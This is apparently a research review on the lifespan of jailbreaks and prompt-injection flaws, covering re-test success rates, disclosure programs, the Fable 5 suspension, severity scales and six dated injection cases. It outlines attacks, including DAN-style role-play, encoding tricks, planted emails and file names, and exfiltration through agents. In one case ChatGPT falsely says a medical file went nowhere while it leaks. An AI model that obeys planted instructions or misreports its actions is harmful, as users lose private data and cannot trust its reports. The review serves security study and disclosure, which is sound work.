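The fixed templates, which included DAN-style role-play and encoded text, have for practical purposes stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 and 17 times respectively.

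The search method was published in December 2023. Chu and colleagues measured a 71 percent success rate for it on GPT-4, using a different judge and different questions. It no longer works on any of the three Anthropic models if the cutoff is 10 percent, but with a cutoff of 5 percent it still works on all of them two and a half years after publication, so the end of its lifespan has not yet been observed.

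Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. Franco tested it with a newer attacker model, so its results are not quite comparable with Fable 5's. But a stronger attacker should help with both kinds of rewording, and the success rate rose about eighteenfold for the single persuasive rewording while less than doubling for the search method. That looks more like a particular weakness in Fable 5.1 than a general effect of the new attacker.

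Fable 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 against the search attack mostly because it more often gave no reply. Opus 4.8 responded to 91 percent of attempts and Fable 5 to 56 percent. Among the attempts that got a response, the success rates were almost the same, at 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5. This is what one would expect if a classifier were stopping requests, though the rates alone can't identify the cause.

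OpenAI's models have had fewer detailed re-tests. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested a new automated attack on several models in May 2026. The researchers disclosed the attack and, after developers had updated their models, tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 50 harmful requests. It was much less effective than in May but still succeeded on 38 percent of the requests according to one judge and 36 percent according to another. Four other attacks, included for comparison, failed every time. With only 50 requests, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, so some of these four attacks might work as often as Franco's search method did on Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the models tested in May, so its better resistance could come from a response to the disclosure or from other differences between the models.

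Models look safer under a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found no universal jailbreaks in the newest Claude and GPT models as of August 2026, or in the earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Franco's results for Opus 4.8 are consistent with this, because an attack that succeeds on 9 percent of requests is far below the cutoff. But since the testers found none in either the older or the newer models, their results can't show whether the newer ones are harder to jailbreak.

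Known techniques remain more useful against some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied eleven of them to eight such models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11 percent without an attack to 19 percent with one. For the three smallest models, it rose by about 21 percentage points, but Maple and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tested so few small models.

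### What a failed re-test shows

When an old prompt fails on a new model, the test dates the failure of that prompt on that model, but the idea behind it may still work. Role-play almost never worked on Anthropic's models as part of Franco's fixed templates, but Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective on the open-weight models. A single lifespan for "role-play jailbreaks" would average these very different results.

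Testers also can't tell from the failure alone why a jailbreak stopped working. The developer may have blocked the prompt deliberately, or general training may have made the model more cautious overall. Testers can partly distinguish these causes by asking the same questions without the jailbreak. If the model refuses more of them than it used to, general caution probably explains some of the change. In the DAN study, the model didn't refuse more of them, which suggests a safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves.

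Three of the larger open-weight models gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak than without one. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. Asking something harmless in the same disguise would help distinguish these explanations.

More capable models can also become newly vulnerable to an old method. In tests by Chu and colleagues, one way of encoding requests succeeded 14 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 49 percent on GPT-4, which was better at reading the encoded text. Someone who tested only GPT-3.5 might have concluded that the method didn't work.

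A jailbreak can appear to be fixed just because the method of judging responses has changed. Huang and colleagues labeled a set of responses by hand and found that 22 percent were real successes. The error rates they report imply that the judging method of Chu and colleagues, rebuilt on GPT-4o mini, would have given a success rate of 92 percent on the same responses. StrongREJECT, another published method, would have given about 8 percent. A tester who used the first method on an old model and the second on a new one would see a large improvement even if both models had given identical answers.

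A study that tracks jailbreaks over time needs to keep the same judge model as well as the same judging instructions. When Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on the more capable GPT-5.1, it missed every real success in their set. A researcher who made that upgrade mid-study could wrongly conclude that all the attacks had stopped working.

This matters less for the break in February 2024. Chu and colleagues report using the same GPT-4-based judging method throughout, and it agreed with human labels on 95 percent of 640 responses. The method seems to count some willing but incomplete answers as successes, so their tests are better evidence that the model began refusing more then than of how much harmful help it gave before.

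The most reliable way to compare the old and new versions of a model would be to test both in the same week, with the same attacker and number of attempts, and have one judge score all the answers without knowing which version produced them. The test would include the original prompts and new ones made by the same methods, because an attacker can use either. This is possible only while the old version remains available.

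Anyone can keep every version of an open-weight model, which makes such comparisons easy. It also means a jailbreak that works on a downloaded model will keep working on that copy indefinitely. The developer can release a more resistant successor, but people can go on using the old weights.

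## From report to fix for jailbreaks

The time to fix a jailbreak starts when the developer learns of the method. The developer may learn of it from a researcher in a bounty program, which pays for reports, from an evaluator invited to test the model, from a stranger's email, or from a public post. The route affects how soon someone at the company reads the report, and it often determines whether outsiders ever learn the dates of the report and the fix.

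### How a report reaches the developer

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the routes open to outside researchers and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty program for weapons jailbreaks | Accepted applicants only; a secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
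| Anthropic | Bounty program for weapons jailbreaks | Accepted applicants only; secrecy continues after a fix |
| Anthropic | HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no secrecy agreement; finders coordinate publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method and no guarantee of a response |
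| SpaceXAI | Email address | The bounty program excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | None specific to jailbreaks | The program for security flaws excludes jailbreaks |

Someone who finds a weapons jailbreak but can't get into a bounty program, or won't sign its agreement, has no safe official way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew at the companies, which most researchers can't do. Looking for jailbreaks can also be legally risky, because asking a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the legal protections companies offer security researchers may not cover this testing.

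Anthropic's two programs have very different terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk, since Anthropic opened the cybersecurity program after the US government's order forced it to suspend Fable 5. They are probably partly right, but secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons. Nobody can take back instructions for making a chemical agent once a jailbreak has released them, whereas a software company can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model has found.

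A secrecy agreement with one developer can delay a fix at another. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and it isn't clear whether someone who reports one under such an agreement may warn the other companies. Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *FMF Information Sharing* that its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the firms to publish how much they use this agreement.

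Evaluators have better access to developers than strangers do. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release and has contacts at others. Developers listen to it, but Gleave says they dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, found for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but it gives no date for a fix.

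A public post needs nobody's permission and may get a company's attention quickly, but it also gives attackers the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X because the alternative is indefinite silence. They also cite complaints on the forum Hacker News about the secrecy agreement in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and the lack of any appeal against a rejected submission. One commenter with relevant interests called the secrecy agreement "a lot to ask", but forum comments can't show how many capable researchers stayed away.

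### Which dates become public

Even a bounty program that publishes its cases may leave out the date of the fix. 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024, rewards researchers for finding jailbreaks in many companies' models and later publishes a page on each case. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "LISP Documentation Transform" Tactic* describes a method that disguises a forbidden request as a formatting task. The method affected three Claude models, and 0DIN rated its severity as low. The page lists a disclosure date of August 19, 2025 and a publication date of August 11, 2026, but no fix date.

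The 357 days between those dates therefore don't measure how long a fix took. Anthropic could have blocked the method within a week or could still have been working on it when the page appeared. The page's date also isn't a reliable starting point for measuring the method's lifespan. 0DIN reserves the full prompts and their variants for paying customers, who also get early access, so some people probably had the method before August 2026, and the public may still not have enough detail to reproduce it.

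Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 but never received a real acknowledgement. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, with evidence of detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI's Grok models resisted the method much better in Barton-Cooper's later tests. The company may have acted on the report without replying, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons, so it could be wrong to record the report as either ignored or acted on.

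### Who judges a report

The developer usually decides whether a reported jailbreak counts, how severe it is and when to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the developer has reasons to understate the problem. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing won't want to confirm a universal jailbreak. When a developer grades reports by unpublished criteria, the finder can't check the decision, and another developer might grade the same method very differently.

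They also suggest that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from answering reports at all, since a written record of a known risk might help someone prove negligence later. Their evidence is indirect. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. Neither shows that a developer has ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons, and a developer might also fail to answer because its safety team is understaffed.

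Each developer could adopt some of their proposed remedies on its own. Secrecy agreements would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish its grading criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. Bounty programs would run all year instead of for a month or two.

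Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC's work with software flaws. It would accept reports, grade them by one standard and notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep the method secret for a limited period while the developers worked on fixes, and could then publish with credit and a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish the time to fix for each model, which would let people compare developers for the first time. One drawback is that its large collection of working jailbreaks would make it an attractive target for thieves.

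In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool can't make developers respond. CNAS would give much of the same work to government agencies, which might have more leverage over developers but could also be slower or more political.

Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible if Google's is about retraining a model and theirs is about updating a classifier. If fixes take a long time, a company shouldn't promise quick ones, but it could still acknowledge a report and tell the finder what it plans to do.

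### Claude Fable 5 from June 9 to July 1

More dates are public for the Fable 5 case than for most, partly because the government became involved. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release.

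A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release and posted screenshots on X as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after it had refused, and left the separate classifiers intact. It also said that some of the posted answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information available elsewhere. Mistaking another model's answers for Fable 5's would have been easy, because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

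Others accepted the claim that the safeguards had failed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Under a broader definition, getting around the model's own refusals can be enough, even if the answer is of little use. By June 30 Anthropic was using a broader definition itself, and described the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor.

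The method that led to the suspension came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Jailbreaks aren't usually reported this way, but the warning had a far greater effect than reports made through the usual routes.

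The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

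Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow.

These dates fill in the seven-event record only partly.

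| Event | Date for the Amazon technique |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Not in Anthropic's timeline |
| Report | June 12 at the latest |
| Acknowledgement | June 12, in Anthropic's public statement |
| Publication | Outline only |
| First change | Withdrawal on June 12; new classifier in use from July 1 |
| Tested fix | Ready by June 30, in use from July 1 |
| First working variant | Not in Anthropic's timeline |

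### Why 19 days is not the time to fix

The 19-day suspension is a poor measure of how long Anthropic took to fix the jailbreak, because its start and end dates are both wrong for that purpose.

The interval starts with the government's order, but Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique by the time it published its statement on June 12 and may have known of it for longer. CNAS says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable the model, which implies that someone had already raised the jailbreak with the company. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention an earlier request. If Amazon found the technique after the release and told Anthropic the same day, the time from the report to the model's return could have been as long as 22 days.

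The end date depended on the government's permission as well as on the classifier, so Anthropic would have had to wait even if the classifier was ready on June 20. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

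Negotiations may have taken up much of the time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. The partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 also suggests that technical work alone didn't set the schedule, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The government may simply have trusted the organizations that got access to it.

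The case is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic would work on an ordinary report. With its best public model offline, the company had an unusually strong reason to hurry and to accept more false alarms. Without the order, it might have taken longer or not blocked the technique at all, because it regarded the behavior as harmless. The dates do show that a developer can train a targeted classifier and get it through a government review in about three weeks.

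### What the new classifier blocks and what it costs

The new classifier's success rate of over 99 percent applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. An attacker who changes the technique may do better, and Anthropic hasn't given the classifier's success rate against altered versions. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

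The fix probably took little away from attackers, because weaker models could do the same work. In Anthropic's tests, the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, so someone using the reported technique might get much the same help there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The classifier can still be useful, because it may also stop related requests on which Fable 5 is far more capable than Opus 4.8. But the 99 percent figure measures only how often Fable 5 withholds an answer, not whether an attacker can get that answer elsewhere.

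Some of the Amazon findings may not have been the routine defensive work Anthropic described. The company later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find in a low-risk category, much of which Anthropic wants to allow. It puts developing exploits in a high-risk category, which Anthropic expects to block. Code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw seems closer to developing exploits. The weaker models' success still supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but the safeguards may have let through more than they were supposed to treat as harmless.

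The main drawback of the fix was more false alarms for ordinary programmers. Anthropic hasn't said how many more there were, but even a small increase can matter because so few requests come from attackers. In an invented example, a model gets a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use a known jailbreak. A new classifier stops 99 of those attacks but also blocks an extra 0.5 percent of the harmless requests. That is about 5,000 harmless requests blocked, or roughly 50 for every attack stopped.

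Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attacks could do. Interrupting fifty debugging sessions would be worthwhile if it prevented a serious attack on a power grid, but hard to justify if it only blocked a vulnerability search that a weaker model would do anyway. The interruptions also do less harm when the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of nothing. Some of them affect defenders, because writing secure code and fixing known flaws look a lot like the early stages of an attack. Anthropic says it doesn't mean to block such work, but its large safety margin blocks some of it.

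Comparisons of repair times should therefore include the false alarm rate before and after each fix. A developer could block almost any reported technique within hours by refusing every request on the subject, which would make its repair time look excellent. It would then have to loosen the restriction, perhaps over several weeks, and that might make the jailbreak work again. Anthropic has said it will keep refining the new classifier to reduce false alarms, and the 99 percent figure will need to be retested after each change.

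### Severity scales

Anthropic published its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks after the suspension and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will persist, so organizations need a common standard like this to decide which ones to deal with first.

The Anthropic draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

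| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
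| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor could raise the level if an attacker can combine the jailbreak with others to do more damage, or if the jailbreak produces a single especially dangerous output, such as a new and serious flaw in widely used software.

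If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right, the Amazon technique has no capability gain, which puts it at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. A jailbreak at the bottom of the scale would then have led to the worldwide suspension of two models. Anthropic could reasonably say this is why governments need a scale. A sceptic could answer that the company drafted the scale after the dispute, and that the only axis that can override all the others is capability gain, where Anthropic's case was strongest. An outside assessor would help, because the rating depends on which tools count as already available to an attacker. A free model that anyone can download clearly counts, but it's less obvious whether another company's model should if it has its own safeguards.

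The discoverability axis could also give finders a reason to publish. A method scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public. That makes sense as a measure of current danger, because more attackers have access to a public method. But a researcher who thinks a developer is responding too slowly could raise the report's severity by posting the method online.

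CNAS has proposed four axes of its own for the government to use. "Universality" is close to Anthropic's breadth. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the answers are, with a low rating for anything already available elsewhere. "Diffusion" covers how many people can get or reproduce the method. "Depth" describes whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which matters when an attacker wants the model to carry out a long operation and not just answer a question.

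The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. It grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating flaws in conventional software.

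### Response deadlines

Anthropic's draft scale sets no deadline for responding to a jailbreak at any level. The three criteria Ferreira gives for the Forum's system describe severity, not response speed. CVSS has no repair deadlines either. Organizations that use it set their own, for example by requiring staff to fix critical flaws within a certain number of days, and developers could do the same with a jailbreak scale.

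Anthropic has made a separate promise that comes closest to a deadline. It will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. This class includes, for example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the time before someone reads a report. But there is no limit on how long confirming the severity may take, and the promise covers only the start of the work, not a tested fix.

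The critics don't propose a number of days either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to have "reasonable time" before a finder publishes, and they note that the customary period for software flaws was a few months. They think a clearinghouse could eventually provide a basis for mandatory timelines. CNAS says only that higher risks call for a stronger and faster response.

A single deadline for all fixes would be hard to choose, since fixing a classifier may take a few weeks and retraining a model may take much longer. Developers could more easily commit to acknowledging every report within a few days and giving the finder a severity rating soon afterwards, because neither step depends on which safeguard needs changing. If they also published the dates of both steps and of the tested fix, outsiders could see whether a delay came from reading the report, arguing about it or repairing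 the system.

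## From report to fix for prompt injection

Prompt injection is better documented than jailbreaking, mainly because it harms the person using the product. It can leak a customer's emails or run commands on their computer, and software companies have dealt with that kind of complaint for decades. They often treat a prompt injection flaw as an ordinary security flaw, publish an advisory and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws.

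The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send private data to an attacker without the recipient clicking anything. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Its catalogue entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on June 11. The copy in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability database lists no known exploitation but describes the attack as automatable. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the entry only for transparency.

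Not every case fits this pattern. CERT/CC's advisory *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* describes a jailbreak nicknamed "Time Bandit", so jailbreaks can get identifiers too. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, looked for a CVE number for a serious ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI had already fixed, but found none.

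The date on a catalogue entry can also mislead. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a programmer's own computer. Rehberger reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic declared it fixed on June 6. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), came out on August 16. Treating that as the fix date would put the time to fix at 82 days instead of 11. Dates in a bug tracker can be just as confusing. Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026) lists a different data leak in the same product as "reported" on June 23, 2026, but that is the date an automated import created Red Hat's entry.

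### Closing a route or making the model resist

A company can repair a prompt injection flaw by closing the route by which data leaves or an action happens, or by making the model less likely to follow the planted instruction. Willison (2025) explains that the first can be enough because data theft needs all three parts of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. If the company removes the way out, the model can still follow the instruction, but the data can't leave.

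The Claude Code flaw shows the difference. Instructions planted in a file could make the agent leak secret keys through network commands that ran without the programmer's approval. The model refused Rehberger's first, direct attempts and wouldn't contact addresses well known from security testing, but it complied when the request was disguised and the address was unfamiliar. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic require approval for these commands. Such a change is small and works however persuasive the planted text is. Anthropic released a fix within 11 days, though the model was presumably about as easy to fool as before.

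Training a model to refuse suspicious data transfers does little good if the model can't tell that a transfer is taking place. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The malicious instructions could come from a prompt the user had copied from a website, or from a customized version of ChatGPT built by an attacker. OpenAI had designed the environment to have no internet access, and the model assumed it had none, so it didn't treat its actions as sending data to an outsider. In one demonstration, a user asked whether an uploaded medical file had gone anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it hadn't, while the researchers' server was receiving the patient's name and a medical assessment.

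OpenAI now offers a product setting that closes some of the routes an injection could use. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced Lockdown Mode for business customers on February 13, 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. The mode restricts live web access to cached pages, blocks images from the internet, and turns off several features, including file downloads and the agent that acts on websites. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, which Willison (2026) quotes, that Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that an injection could still make an answer wrong.

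Closing one route leaves the others open, and new features add more. The same month Lockdown Mode launched, ChatGPT gained a preview for web pages written in a chat. The security firm Check Point later found that popup windows opened from the preview could escape its restrictions, letting an attacker steal chats even with Lockdown Mode on. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that another firm, Parameter Labs, had published a different flaw in the same preview a week earlier, which could let an attacker take over a user's account after a single click in a shared chat.

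In some products, the capability that attackers exploit is also the main feature. In an example from OpenAI, a planted email makes the agent in its Atlas browser send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI could prevent this by removing the agent's ability to send email, but then the agent couldn't send the out-of-office reply either. The remaining options are to ask the user before sending each message or to make the model better at ignoring planted instructions.

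Brodt and colleagues compare how much upkeep different defenses need. They rate training a model on known attacks as needing a lot of upkeep, because each new kind of attack calls for more training, and they expect it only to make attacks less likely to succeed. They class sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a sealed-off environment, as outright prevention. Another design has the agent settle its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. This needs little upkeep and stops an injection from adding steps to the plan, but an injection may still corrupt the planned steps. For example, an agent that planned to send one email wouldn't send a second, but it might put the wrong thing in the first.

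### Six dated cases

The table covers six flaws that researchers published between June 2025 and November 2026. In each, an attacker could use malicious instructions to take data or trigger actions in a deployed product, or a barrier meant to contain such instructions failed. Each has a public fix date or a public refusal to fix. The six are a convenience sample, so flaws that drew press coverage or came with a detailed write-up are over-represented.

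| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 | Its own servers |
| Claude Code, network commands | May 26, 2025 | June 6, 2025 | August 2025 | The program, in a new version |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, file names | July 9, 2025 (first contact) | No fix planned | After August 6, 2025 | Nothing |
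| Claude Code, sandbox setting | November 21, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | December 2, 2025 | A setting that had allowed all traffic when it should have blocked it |
| ChatGPT, code environment | Not given | February 20, 2026 | March 30, 2026 | The hidden outbound channel |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode bypass | Not given | September 18, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | Two popup permissions, now removed |

Only three cases have both a report date and a fix date. Anthropic fixed the sandbox setting in 5 days and the network commands in 11, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in roughly four months. EchoLeak's dates are public only by month. Information Security Buzz puts the fix in May, which gives a time to fix of between 90 and 150 days, while heise online gives a total of around five months. The median across the three cases is 11 days whichever EchoLeak figure is used.

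A median of three cases is very fragile, especially when two concern the same product. If the GitHub case, which was still unfixed when observation ended, is included as a fourth, a Kaplan–Meier estimate still gives a median of 11 days, because half of the four had been fixed by day 11. A second unfixed case would raise the median to EchoLeak's four months. So the sample supports the claim that a company can repair this kind of flaw in a week or two, but gives little evidence of how long a typical repair takes.

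Even these few intervals depend on when the company first knew of the problem. Someone had raised the sandbox problem publicly on GitHub on November 18, three days before the report in the table. If Anthropic noticed it then, the fix took 8 days, not 5. The leak from ChatGPT's code environment is harder to time because OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. Counting from the date of Check Point's report would therefore give too short an interval.

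Who confirmed the fix also matters. For the Lockdown Mode bypass, September 18 is the day OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions. Check Point then retested and found that its technique no longer worked. Anthropic gave Rehberger the fix date for the network commands in Claude Code. A variant of either attack could still work after its fix date. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that the security firm Radware needed only modest effort to revive a leak that OpenAI had blocked.

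Outsiders can more easily measure the wait between fix and publication. It was 6 days for the sandbox setting, 38 for ChatGPT's code environment and 48 for the Lockdown Mode bypass. It was between 11 and 41 days for EchoLeak, and between 8 and 10 weeks for the network commands in Claude Code. The median is 38 days, or up to 41 if Microsoft fixed EchoLeak at the start of May. This interval mostly reflects how long finders and companies agreed to wait, so a shorter one wouldn't mean companies were working faster.

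In these five cases, the fix came before the finder's write-up or the catalogue entry. Apart from the sandbox problem, which had surfaced on GitHub, the methods seem to have stopped working by the time others could read about them. That is an advantage over jailbreaks posted on social media, but it partly reflects how the cases were selected, since finders who cooperate with a company are also the ones who can say when it fixed the flaw.

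Users can still be exposed for a long time before anyone reports a flaw. ChatGPT's page preview had existed since February 2026, so the hole in Lockdown Mode could have been open for up to seven months. Duggan notes that Check Point doesn't say when OpenAI set the faulty permissions, and that nobody has reported an attack that used them.

Every fix in the table whose details are public changed the software around the model, so the 11-day median measures how long it takes to close an attack route. No comparable figure exists for making a model resist prompt injection, because that work has no clear end and companies rarely publish its dates.

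### Refusals and silent fixes

GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, is the one case in the table with no fix. Instructions hidden in a project's file names could influence the assistant, although the user also had to approve some of its actions by mistake. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* shows how much time can pass before anyone assesses a report. The security firm first contacted GitHub on July 9, 2025, and wrote again on July 15. GitHub replied that it took reports only through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable said it was unable to use. Tenable learned where to send the report on August 6, four weeks after its first message, when it noticed that the assistant's code had become public, along with a file that directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's owner.

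The vendor then decided that this wasn't a security issue, because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, is supposed to protect them. Someone who opens a stranger's project and declares it trustworthy does accept some risk, but they may trust it enough to read it without expecting its file names to act as instructions to their assistant. Prompt injection reports can get stuck in arguments over definitions, just as jailbreak reports do, and better record-keeping makes those arguments visible without settling them.

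A larger set of reports comes from Rehberger, who published flaws in AI agents almost daily in August 2025. In *The Summer of Johann*, written mid-month, Willison (2025) called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how common these problems still were. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which cover ChatGPT and many coding agents, including Cursor, Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. Several products appear three or four times, often for different ways they could leak data.

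The introduction to the series, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), says that vendors had fixed many of the flaws and that some vendors hadn't responded. The list of posts doesn't show how many flaws were fixed or how many got no response. Two titles mention a fix, both for the coding agent Amp, and two include a CVE number, but titles don't reliably show whether a flaw was fixed. The title of the Claude Code post doesn't mention a fix, although Anthropic had released one two months earlier.

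The series would still make a better sample than the six cases in the table. Rehberger published on a schedule, whether or not a vendor had fixed the flaw, so the series includes slow and silent vendors as well as quick ones. Someone could calculate a survival curve from the report and fix dates in the posts, after excluding the few that cover general risks or demonstrations rather than a flaw in one product. The curve would describe only one skilled finder's reports, mostly on coding agents, in a single year.

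Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents, 21 of them from 2025 and January 2026. Those 21 include seven attacks on coding assistants and six on workplace tools. The list gives a month and a target for each entry but no fix dates. They picked prominent cases, which may have received attention sooner than obscure ones.

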